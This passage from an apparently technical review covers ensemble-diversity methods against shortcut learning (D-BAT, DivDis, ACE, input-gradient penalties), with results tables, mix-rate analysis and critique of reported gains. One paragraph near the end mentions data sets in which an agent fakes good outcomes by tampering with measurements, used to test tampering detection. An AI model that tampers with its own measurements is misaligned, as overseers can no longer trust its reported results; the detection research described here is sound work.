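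| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On the artificial data, ERM is at or near chance and D-BAT clearly finds the second cue. The last column shows what happened when the unlabelled images came from somewhere other than the target. For MNIST-CIFAR, the researchers paired digits with frogs, cats and other things that were neither cars nor trucks. Most of the gain disappeared, plausibly because a network can disagree about a frog without learning to recognise a truck. (On Colored MNIST the last column comes from an easier task with five digits, where ERM scored 27.1%.)

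Results on the natural data sets are more mixed. The gain is 2.7 points on Waterbirds, but on Office-Home it is within the variation between runs. With other unlabelled images, there is no gain on Office-Home, where the method and ERM both scored 51.7%.

Collecting suitable unlabelled images may not always be necessary. In the 2025 workshop paper *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues generate them with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. At certain stages of training, such a model can combine features in new ways even if its training images contain only correlated features. Ensembles trained to disagree on the generated images generalised about as well as earlier methods that used collected data.

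### Complete correlations in realistic data

Lee and colleagues made bird type and background completely correlated in the Waterbirds training set by removing all waterbirds on land and all landbirds on water. They used the original validation images, without labels, as target data. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using target labels to choose the better member of that ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, as would be expected if neither network relied on the bird.

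They treated CelebA and MultiNLI in the same way, using several pairs of attributes for CelebA. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of each method, including a version of DivDis without the loss term that discourages predicting the same class for every input.

| Label and spurious cue | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis without the term | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird, background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
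| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 62.0% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy makeup, big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 67.4% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI: relation, negation | 22.8% | 39.8% | 67.6% | 71.5% |

DivDis led by a wide margin in four of the six cases. For wavy hair it did worse than ERM, possibly because ERM already relied largely on the hair, which would leave little for a second head to add. The extra term improved results by four to six points in four cases and made almost no difference in the other two.

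None of the competing methods used the unlabelled images or had any source examples in which the cues conflicted, so a large gap is unsurprising. Two of the baselines also differ more than one would expect from averaging two similar networks. On Waterbirds, a single ERM network scored 7.0% and the ensemble of two scored 34.8%.

Benoit and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment in 2023 with the published code for both methods. DivDis reached 70.5%, D-BAT 67.7% and ERM 30.1%. They had switched off DivDis's data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and used a different build of the data set, which may explain why DivDis scored twelve points lower than in the original paper. Both methods still beat ERM by about 40 points, but this advantage depended on pre-training. With networks trained from scratch, DivDis scored 25.0% and D-BAT 15.0%.

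In 2025, Daniels and colleagues tested these methods on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where a few training birds appear on the wrong background. Worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE, 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ERM and 33.1% for D-BAT. D-BAT's results had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs, and its average accuracy was 60.2%, far below the 88.7% in the original paper. When the first model was trained on background labels, D-BAT's average accuracy rose to 89.6%, which supports the explanation that D-BAT needs a first model that relies on a single cue.

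### Medical images

Camelyon17 has no designed spurious cue, so it better indicates whether these methods are useful outside constructed problems. In 2022, Lee and colleagues reported that DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on the new hospital. The next best method, NoisyStudent, which trains a network on its own predictions for unlabelled images, reached 86.7%. Four other methods that use unlabelled data scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. DivDis's lead is moderate, since the standard deviations of the top two are just under two points. DivDis also usually uses 16 target labels to select a head.

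D-BAT reached an even higher 93.1% in the same month, but it used unlabelled images from the test hospital. With images from the validation hospital instead, it reached 88.8%. Its ERM baseline of 80.3% was also ten points above the 70.3% that Koh and colleagues reported.

It is unclear how much of D-BAT's gain comes from disagreement. The best $\alpha$ on Camelyon17 was one millionth, the smallest value tested. At that weight, an unlabelled image has as much influence as a labelled one only after the network has become about 99.9999% confident in the labelled one. Some of the gain may instead come from the network's normalisation layers, which rescale activations to suit the images they receive and could adjust when the new hospital's images pass through the network. One could test this by passing the same images through the network with $\alpha$ set to zero.

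Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on chest X-rays, where classifiers can learn a known shortcut. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the condition. The unlabelled data was split evenly between images with and without drains. For patients without a drain, DivDis achieved a ranking score of 0.737, compared with 0.717 for ERM (0.5 is chance). For patients with a drain, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.904 for ERM. The improvement for patients without a drain is small, and they remain much harder to diagnose.

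### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

A set of predictors that disagree on unfamiliar inputs can also indicate when not to trust a prediction. If one model is confident that an image shows a cow and another is equally confident that it shows a camel, their average is close to 50%. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The unlabelled data were mostly the other eight digits, and the test images were artificial blends of a zero and a one, including blends exaggerated beyond either digit. Ordinary pairs and D-BAT pairs both classified 99% of real digits correctly. The ordinary pairs were uncertain only about images near the boundary between the classes, while the D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about images far from it.

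In a second test, ensembles of four networks learned five classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then classified images from the related collection CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often classified these unfamiliar images with confidence above 90%, whereas most of D-BAT's confidences were below 70%. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for the ordinary ensemble. But D-BAT had an advantage because its unlabelled images came from the other five classes of CIFAR-10, which resemble CIFAR-100 far more than most unexpected inputs would.

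*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses disagreement to test whether a shift is harmful. It trains classifiers to fit the source data while disagreeing with a given model's labels on a sample that may have shifted. The loss lowers the probability of the given model's label and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, so when there are many classes, it doesn't push the classifier toward an arbitrary wrong one.

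## How the unlabelled data and the network decide which alternatives are found

D-BAT and DivDis both need unlabelled photographs in which the background and the animal conflict, but each works best with a different proportion of them. Benoit and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when the proportion is wrong, and found that the network's architecture and pre-training matter about as much as the proportion does.

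### Mix rate and spurious ratio

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled examples on which the cues imply different labels, so it is 40% if 400 of 1,000 photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. With more than two cues, Daniels and colleagues count every example on which at least two cues imply different labels. Benoit and colleagues instead use the spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the spurious cue gives the correct label. With two cues, this is one minus the mix rate, or 60% here. A complete spurious correlation has a spurious ratio of 100% and a mix rate of zero.

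Developers usually don't know the mix rate of their unlabelled data. Counting the conflicts would require labels for both the animal and the background, and with those labels they could train a cow detector directly.

### The two-dimensional case

Benoit and colleagues prove their main result for points in a square with corners at $\pm 1$. Labelled points fill the upper left and lower right quadrants. The correct label depends on whether a point is left or right of the centre, so the correct boundary is vertical. The spurious cue is the point's height, which gives a horizontal boundary. All classifiers are straight lines through the centre, and the first model has already learned the horizontal one. The result describes the second model that D-BAT and DivDis-Seq would each add. Benoit and colleagues built DivDis-Seq as a sequential version of DivDis, which normally trains its heads together,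 so that it differs from D-BAT only in its loss.

Suppose first that the unlabelled points come only from the upper right and lower left quadrants, where the cues always conflict. D-BAT looks for a line that disagrees with the first model on all of these points. The correct vertical boundary does, as does the horizontal boundary with its answers reversed. Every line between these two that runs through the labelled quadrants also does, provided the two classes are on the right sides of it. Only the vertical boundary also gets every labelled point right, so D-BAT selects it.

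DivDis-Seq looks for predictions that are independent of the first model's, which here means matching the first model on half of the unlabelled points. The vertical boundary matches it on none of them. The diagonal is the only line that fits the labels and matches the first model on half of the unlabelled points, but it is right on only half of the conflicting points. If all four quadrants are equally common in the test data, its accuracy is 75%.

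When the unlabelled points fill all four quadrants, the mix rate is 50%. The vertical boundary fits every label and agrees with the horizontal boundary on exactly half of the unlabelled points, so DivDis-Seq selects it. D-BAT's loss is lowest for a model that disagrees with the horizontal boundary everywhere, including the two quadrants where the labels require agreement. According to the proposition, D-BAT returns the reversed horizontal boundary, which misclassifies all the labelled points and half of the test points.

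The proof of this last step assumes that every predicted probability is exactly 0 or 1. Agreement on a single point then adds $-\ln 0$, which is infinite, to the loss, and Benoit and colleagues conclude that the source loss cannot outweigh it. But if the source loss is cross-entropy, a misclassified labelled point also adds an infinite amount, so the argument needs a bounded source loss. In their experiments, which used ordinary probabilities, D-BAT did return the reversed boundary when the weight on disagreement was large enough.

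For mix rates in between, one can work out DivDis-Seq's boundary from areas. Let $m$ be the mix rate. In the upper half of the square, the unlabelled points fill the conflicting quadrant, with area 1, and an adjoining strip of area $(1-m)/m$, for a total of $1/m$. The first model gives all these points the same answer. The second must give that answer to half of them, an area of $1/(2m)$. A line that leans to the right of vertical by an angle $\tau$ gives it to the strip and to a triangle of area $\tfrac{1}{2}\tan\tau$. Setting the two areas equal gives

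$$\tan\tau = 2 - \frac{1}{m}$$

The triangle and its mirror image in the lower half contain all the errors, so the error on a balanced test set is $\tfrac{1}{4}\tan\tau$.

| Mix rate | Tilt of DivDis-Seq's boundary | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0° | 100% |
| 60% | 18° | 92% |
| 75% | 34° | 83% |
| 100% | 45° | 75% |

In experiments with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, D-BAT's boundary also turned gradually, from the correct one at a mix rate of 100% to the reversed one at 50%. The pattern was the same when a small neural network replaced the straight line. The original DivDis, which trains its heads together, recovered both cues at 50% and missed the correct one at 100%.

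### Mix rates in image data

Benoit and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST-CIFAR and on digits paired with clothing, using LeNet, a small convolutional network. The cues agreed in every labelled image, and the researchers set the mix rate by changing how often, for example, zeros appeared with trucks in the unlabelled images. D-BAT again did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and each lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other rates.

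Both fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero, because the unlabelled images then have the same correlation as the source data and provide no way to tell the cues apart. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for environments that do not vary the spurious cue.

Even when the researchers used labelled balanced images to tune the weight on the diversity loss separately for each mix rate, D-BAT still performed best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%.

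The effect was much smaller on CelebA, where gender perfectly predicted the label, hair colour, in the training data. The table shows average test accuracy.

| Mix rate of the unlabelled faces | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method does best at the mix rate the theory predicts, but using the rate that suits the other method lowers its average score by less than two points. At 100%, where D-BAT should have the advantage, the two are level. The drop could be larger in the worst group, but Benoit and colleagues don't report worst-group results for this experiment. Still, the 30-point figure comes from artificial image pairs and a small network, and it may overstate the problem for realistic data.

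### The choice of network

Pre-training accounted for most of both methods' success on the version of Waterbirds with a complete correlation. Benoit and colleagues therefore compared ten starting networks, each a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer (ViT, which processes an image as a sequence of patches). Two had random weights, and eight had been pre-trained on ImageNet in different ways. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and average accuracy on Office-Home for five of the pre-trained networks. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO pre-train without labels.

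| Network and pre-training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: D-BAT | Waterbirds: DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
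| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

The gap between the best and second-best network ranges from 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and data set. No network is best on both data sets. DivDis does best on Office-Home with the label-trained ViT, but with that network it does worse than ERM on Waterbirds. ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict how well a network will do. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy of those compared, but with it DivDis scored 13 points below ERM on Office-Home.

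The diversity loss appears to help more on Waterbirds than on Office-Home. On Waterbirds, no ERM model exceeds 36% worst-group accuracy, and D-BAT more than doubles the accuracy of the label-trained ResNet-50. On Office-Home, replacing that ResNet-50 with the ViT adds 17.6 points to plain ERM, while D-BAT adds 3.3 points to the ViT. For a problem like Office-Home, trying several networks would help more than adding a diversity loss.

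The network matters because the source labels and the diversity loss also allow useless solutions that label the target data almost at random. Benoit and colleagues checked whether D-BAT and DivDis return such solutions. They trained two networks from different seeds on each labelling of the images and measured how often the two agreed on new images. High agreement indicates that this kind of network learns the labelling easily. On Waterbirds, the two networks agreed on 84% of images for the correct labelling and on 55% when the target labels were random. For labellings found without pre-training, agreement was 89% with D-BAT and 91% with DivDis.

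These labellings were therefore regular and easy to learn, but their worst-group accuracy was only 25.3% and 28.9%. With pre-training, agreement in the same set of runs was still high, at 86% for both methods, and worst-group accuracy rose to 59.1% and 81.3%. Networks with and without pre-training both found alternatives that were easy for them to learn, but pre-training made the alternative much more likely to be based on the bird.

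### The best network depends on the unlabelled data

The mix rate is defined for a particular pair of cues, and different networks may learn different shortcuts first, so the same unlabelled images can have a mix rate of 100% for one network and 50% for another. Benoit and colleagues constructed an example with CIFAR-10 in which the correct task was to separate five of the classes from the other five. They added two artificial labellings as shortcuts, one that a plain fully connected network learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 learns easily. The training set contained about 12,000 images on which both shortcuts gave the correct label.

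They then selected two sets of about 24,000 unlabelled images and trained D-BAT with each network on each set. The table shows test accuracy on similar images.

| Unlabelled images | Fully connected | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network's shortcut always wrong, ResNet's wrong half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's shortcut always wrong, fully connected network's wrong half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

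D-BAT works when the network's own shortcut is always wrong on the unlabelled images, and otherwise does little better than chance. Changing the unlabelled images while keeping the training set fixed reverses which network performs better. The same construction with a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 gave a milder reversal. The vision transformer scored 76.4% and the ResNet-18 58.1% with one unlabelled set, while they scored 68.1% and 79.0% with the other.

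The researchers chose these images to produce this result, a procedure they compare to an adversarial attack, so the example shows that the result is possible but not how often it occurs. They tested only D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly. The result is still a reason to be careful about reusing the best network from one data set on another.

### More than two predictors

Benoit and colleagues tested whether training more predictors could make up for a poor network or an unsuitable mix rate, since one of the predictors might be the right one. They used the second-best network for each method and data set, and reported the accuracy of the best predictor in each collection. On Waterbirds, DivDis scored 49.4% with two predictors, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five, with standard deviations of up to ten points. On Office-Home, it fell from 55.9% with two predictors to 53.1%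 with five.

D-BAT trains its models one after another, so later models can't lower the best score, but they didn't raise it much either. On Waterbirds, the second model scored 57.1%, and the next three scored about 45% each. On Office-Home, the best score rose from 61.9% to 62.6%.

DivDis got worse with many more heads, up to 64. The researchers suspect that this is because its diversity loss, which averages over all pairs of heads, becomes hard to optimise. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so one pair of identical heads hardly affects the average. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead, but didn't test this.

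Waterbirds has only two designed cues, so a third predictor may have had nothing useful to learn. Four heads did have something to learn in Lee and colleagues' collages, which have four designed cues. The results rule out extra predictors as a general remedy for a badly chosen network, but they don't show that two predictors are always enough.

Benoit and colleagues recommend estimating the mix rate and using it to combine the two losses, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate. They also suggest giving each predictor its own architecture and pre-training.

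### Concept extrapolation

Another line of work, which led to a method called ACE, started from the mix rate problem and builds on concept extrapolation. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define this as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from the context in which it was defined to a more general one. They present it as necessary for AI alignment, because the concepts used to specify a system's goal may diverge as the world changes. For a classifier, Daniels and colleagues define the problem as using labelled source data and unlabelled target data to reproduce a human concept, such as "cow", on the target distribution.

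The blog post *Different way classifiers can be diverse* proposed early on that classifiers should agree on the labelled data and differ on a second, unlabelled set. Using the example of telling lions from huskies, it argues that requiring two networks to have different weights might not be enough, because both could still classify by colour in different ways.

The company Aligned AI later turned the problem into a benchmark, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In its HappyFaces data set, every labelled photograph of a smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it, and every labelled photograph of an unsmiling face has "SAD". An algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for text, because either could be what the developers want. A person can then settle which one to use by labelling a single unsmiling face marked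 "HAPPY".

Methods that need few conflicting images do better on the benchmark. In the paper that introduced it, DivDis did best near a mix rate of 50%, while the paper's own method classified 92.5% of images correctly at a mix rate of 10%. An algorithm that fits the labelled images and guesses on every conflict would score 75%, so only scores above that show that a method does better than guessing.

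### How ACE selects its disagreements

Like DivDis, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) trains several heads on a shared network, and each head has to fit the source labels. ACE applies its loss on the unlabelled data only to the examples on which the heads are already most likely to disagree.

For two heads, let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the probabilities that they assign to "cow". ACE ranks the unlabelled photographs in a batch by $(1-p_1)\,p_2$, the probability that the first head answers "camel" and the second "cow", and puts the top $k$ in a set $A$. It ranks them again by $p_1(1-p_2)$, for the opposite disagreement, and puts the top $k$ in a set $B$. The loss is

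$$L_T = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in A}\big[\ln(1-p_1(x)) + \ln p_2(x)\big] - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in B}\big[\ln p_1(x) + \ln(1-p_2(x))\big]$$

Suppose that the first head leans towards the background, the second leans slightly towards the animal, and $k=1$.

| Photograph | First head: "cow" | Second head: "cow" | Chance of "camel", "cow" | Chance of "cow", "camel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 95% | 90% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
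| Cow on sand | 30% | 60% | **42%** | 12% |
| Camel on grass | 65% | 45% | 15.8% | **35.8%** |
| Camel on sand | 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

ACE selects the cow on sand for $A$ and the camel on grass for $B$. It then labels the cow on sand "camel" for the first head and "cow" for the second, so the next training step makes both heads more confident in their different answers. The other two photographs don't contribute to the loss. D-BAT's loss, by contrast, would be largest for the cow on grass and the camel on sand, where the heads should agree.

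Each head trains towards a definite label, so the heads disagree confidently. According to Daniels and colleagues, this also keeps joint training stable, because each head's gradient no longer depends on the other head's current probabilities. The definite labels also push the heads' boundaries away from the selected photographs and towards regions with few examples, where Daniels and colleagues assume the boundaries of human concepts tend to lie. If photographs halfway between a cow and a camel are rare, a cow detector's boundary runs through a sparse region, while the boundary of a detector that blends background and animal may run through a dense one.

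### The lower bound on the mix rate

ACE sets $k$ from an assumed lower bound on the mix rate. By default, it divides the bound equally between the two kinds of disagreement. With 64 unlabelled photographs in a batch, a bound of 50% gives $k = 16$ for each kind and a bound of 10% gives $k = 3$. The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so ACE begins with the clearest disagreements.

Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of classifiers has the lowest possible ACE loss exactly when the bound for each kind of disagreement doesn't exceed its true frequency. If a bound is too high, ACE has to select some photographs on which the correct classifiers agree. They also show that the correct pair has the lowest possible D-BAT loss only at a mix rate of 100%, and the lowest possible DivDis loss only when the cues are independent on the target. Independent cues can have a mix rate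 other than 50%. If 90% of the unlabelled photographs show camels and, independently, 90% show sand, the mix rate is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$.

This property doesn't guarantee that training finds the correct pair. Daniels and colleagues point out that ERM has it too, because ERM ignores the unlabelled data and gives a perfect score to many pairs, including the correct one. A very low bound is therefore safe but does little to separate the heads.

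The proof also treats the unlabelled data as one set, but training uses small batches. When the mix rate and the bound are both 50%, a batch of 64 contains 16 cows on sand on average, and almost half of all batches contain fewer, which forces errors. Setting the bound somewhat below the expected mix rate would avoid many of these errors.

For cases where one kind of conflict is much more common than the other, a variant of ACE pools the two rankings and selects the strongest disagreements of either kind. Daniels and colleagues used this variant for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and used the equal division for the artificial data sets. Using the wrong variant reduced accuracy considerably, so choosing between them requires a further assumption about the target.

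### Tuning without target labels

When grass predicts the label perfectly in the source data, a grass detector scores 100% on held-out source data, so accuracy there can't help to choose settings. Daniels and colleagues add ACE's loss on held-out unlabelled target data to the source loss and choose the settings with the lowest total. For ACE, this total correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate.

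They also propose using the validation loss to choose the bound. In theory, the loss stays about the same as the bound increases, until the bound exceeds the true mix rate and the forced errors begin. One could therefore train ACE with many bounds and keep the highest that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. But they chose the threshold for a noticeable increase knowing the true mix rates and test results, so the procedure still needs to be tested on new data.

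ACE still needs a few target labels at the end to decide which head represents the intended concept. In their experiments, Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to match heads to cues.

### ACE's results

In their main experiment, Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six data sets with complete correlations, at mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They measured accuracy on both cues, because the aim was to recover both, and ran ACE with bounds of 10% and 50%. The version with the low bound did best at a mix rate of 10%. The version with the high bound did poorly at mix rates below 50% but did best at 50% and above, beating DivDis at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, the mix rates that suit those methods.

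ACE therefore works over a wider range of mix rates than the older methods, as long as the bound is roughly right, though neither version did well everywhere. D-BAT's typical result was low at every mix rate, probably because in several of the data sets neither cue is clearly simpler than the other.

The next table gives the full results for ordinary Waterbirds, where the target's mix rate is about 50%. The figures are test accuracies in percent, with standard deviations. For the last column, the researchers trained one head on bird labels and the other on background labels.

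| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group | Worst group with background labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 50% | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 75.6 ± 7.0 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 66.9 ± 3.2 |
| ACE, bound 10% | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 54.3 ± 8.8 |
| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 50.3 ± 5.4 |

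ACE's worst-group accuracy is 3.2 points higher than DivDis's, but this gap is well within DivDis's variation between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that ACE is better at recognising the birds. ACE's other head is almost 18 points better than DivDis's at detecting the background. The choice of bound matters more for worst-group accuracy than the choice between ACE and DivDis. With a bound of 10%, ACE's worst-group accuracy is 17 points lower and hardly differs from ERM's.

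Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on two data sets where language models had to distinguish genuine good outcomes from ones that an agent had faked by tampering with the measurements. ACE did better than DivDis on both. A probe trained to recognise evidence of tampering did best, with ranking scores of 0.985 and 0.961, but unlike ACE, it used cases where measurements contradicted each other.

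### Open problems and later work

ACE replaces a hidden assumption about the mix rate with an explicit bound, but someone still has to choose that bound, and choosing it from the data takes many training runs. ACE's heads, like those of DivDis, can also disagree about an irrelevant feature such as brightness. Daniels and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, penalising differences between the network's representations of source and target data, which might remove features that only distinguish the two. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) criticise the need for a separate set of out-of-distribution examples in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*.

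*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that common disagreement losses are inconsistent, meaning that a model can minimise the loss without maximising actual disagreement, even with unlimited data. One of them is the loss used in the test for harmful shifts. The paper proposes a consistent replacement and suggests that methods such as D-BAT could benefit from a sounder loss. On balanced data, however, even a loss that maximised disagreement perfectly would favour a second model that always contradicts the first, so D-BAT would still depend on the mix rate.

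*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, 2026) argues that underspecification also affects methods that update a single trained model on unlabelled target data. These methods often adjust the model until its predictions become confident, but quite different updates can make it equally confident while producing different decision boundaries. Shamsi's method explores several updates at once. It improved results by 3–4% when the target data mixed several kinds of shift, and by 1–2.5% when label frequencies changed.

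## Diversity from input gradients, combined networks and similarity penalties

D-BAT, DivDis and ACE all need unlabelled photographs in which the cues conflict. Developers preparing for a shift before it happens may not have any, so other researchers have looked for diversity in how networks respond to changes in the source data. A grass detector and a cow detector give the same answer for every source photograph, but replacing the grass with sand changes only the grass detector's answer. A network's input gradient measures its sensitivity to very small changes in the input, and computing it requires no target data.

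### Perpendicular gradients

Suppose again that the input has two entries, $g$ for grass and $b$ for body shape. The grass detector $f_1 = g$ has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and the cow detector $f_2 = b$ has the gradient $(0, 1)$. If $g$ falls by 0.1, $f_1$ falls by 0.1 and $f_2$ stays the same. The two gradients are perpendicular, so a small change to the input along one gradient doesn't affect the other detector.

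Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, turned this into a training method. They call two classifiers locally independent if tiny random changes to the input have statistically independent effects on the two outputs. Let $\delta$ be Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. If the noise is small enough,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

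Both outputs then change by a weighted sum of the same noise. The correlation between the two changes is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the gradients, and their mutual information in bits is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\cos^2\theta)$. This is 0.5 bits at 45° and zero at 90°. The objective for $M$ classifiers adds the squared cosine to their ordinary losses:

$$\min\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} L_S(f_m) + \lambda \sum_{a<b} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos^2(\nabla f_a(x), \nabla f_b(x))\big]$$

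The exact opposite of a grass detector has the gradient $(-1, 0)$ and a squared cosine of 1 with the grass detector, so it gets the same penalty as a copy. The first classifier doesn't have to rely on grass alone. The ERM classifier from the discussion of gradient starvation weighted grass and shape nine to one, so its gradient is proportional to $(9, 1)$. A classifier with the gradient $(-1, 9)$ is perpendicular to it, still fits every source photograph, and gives the cow on the beach an output of $1 + 9 = +10$.

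In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, the signs of $2xy$ and $x^2-y^2$ both matched the label of every training point. Each function depends on both inputs, but their gradients are perpendicular everywhere. An ordinary network learned a blend of the two, while two networks trained with the penalty recovered the two functions fairly well. In another test, which had eight inputs, any one of four two-input rules was enough to predict the labels. Logistic regression and decision trees also blended the rules, so blending isn't specific to neural networks.

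### Why raw pixels cause trouble

On photographs, two networks can have perpendicular gradients and still use the same cue. Ross and colleagues point out that some pixels never change in the training set, such as a corner that is always black. Two grass detectors could each have a gradient of 1 on the grass and 10 on a different constant pixel. Their gradients would be $(1, 10, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 10)$, with a squared cosine of about 0.0001, yet they would give identical answers for every training photograph. Two networks could also both detect the pasture, one from its odd-numbered pixels and the other from its even-numbered ones.

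Ross and colleagues suggest computing the gradients with respect to the output of a frozen encoder instead. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. In their labelled drawings of simple shapes, the shape's size and both its coordinates predicted the label. They trained the encoder on the full data set, where size and position vary separately. The classifiers therefore needed no unlabelled examples in which these cues conflict, but the encoder had already been trained on such examples.

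### Evading the simplicity bias

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained much larger collections of classifiers. Their penalty is the dot product of the gradients, summed over pairs of classifiers and training examples:

$$\lambda \sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{k} \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the classifiers' input for example $k$, either raw pixels or the output of an encoder, and $g_i$ is the score that classifier $i$ gives to its predicted class. Unlike the squared cosine, the dot product also shrinks when the gradients do, so the penalty also makes the classifiers less sensitive to their input overall.

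The same first-order approximation explains why predictions should differ after a shift. Near a training example $h_k$, the output is about $g_i(h_k) + (h-h_k)\cdot\nabla g_i(h_k)$. The source loss makes the first term similar for all classifiers, so different gradients make their predictions diverge as $h$ moves away from $h_k$. The approximation is reliable only for small moves, and replacing a pasture with a beach is a large one, so this argument motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that the predictions will differ.

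Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on the collages of four small images, using small networks that work directly on the pixels. For each image type, the table shows the accuracy of the best model in the collection on collages where only that type of image predicts the label.

| Training | Models | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, different seeds | 32 | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
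| Gradient penalty | 8 | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 32 | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 96 | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Upper limit | – | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary networks relied on the digits alone. With the penalty, every run produced models for all four image types, and each model typically did well on only one of them. DivDis reached 53.4% on the photographs with four heads and unlabelled target collages. The gradient penalty doesn't need those collages, but someone has to find the right model among dozens, and these figures assume that the right one is always chosen.

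Training the models one after another, as D-BAT does, worked badly here. Each new model differed only slightly from the last, perhaps by using another pixel of the digit, and never relied on a different part of the collage.

For natural images, Teney and colleagues put the classifiers on top of a frozen, pre-trained ResNet, so the penalty could only help them use cues that the ResNet already extracted. One data set shows six activities, each in a setting that changes between training and testing, such as climbing on rock in training and on ice in testing. With the penalty, the accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. But two penalties unrelated to diversity, one of them spectral decoupling, reached 67.0%. On PACS, where the test images come in a style missing from training, such as sketches, the best model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

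### Keeping the gradients relevant

*Predicting is not Understanding*, the follow-up, addresses the problem of dead pixels. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel grids, known as the data manifold. A network's sensitivity to changes that lead off the manifold has no effect on its predictions for real images. Teney and colleagues therefore also penalise the part of each gradient that points off it:

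$$\big\|P_x(\nabla f(x)) - \nabla f(x)\big\|^2$$

$P_x$ projects a direction onto an approximation of the manifold learned from unlabelled images. In the example above, the projection would remove the gradients of 10 on the dead pixels, leaving the two grass detectors with parallel gradients. The independence penalty could then push the detectors apart.

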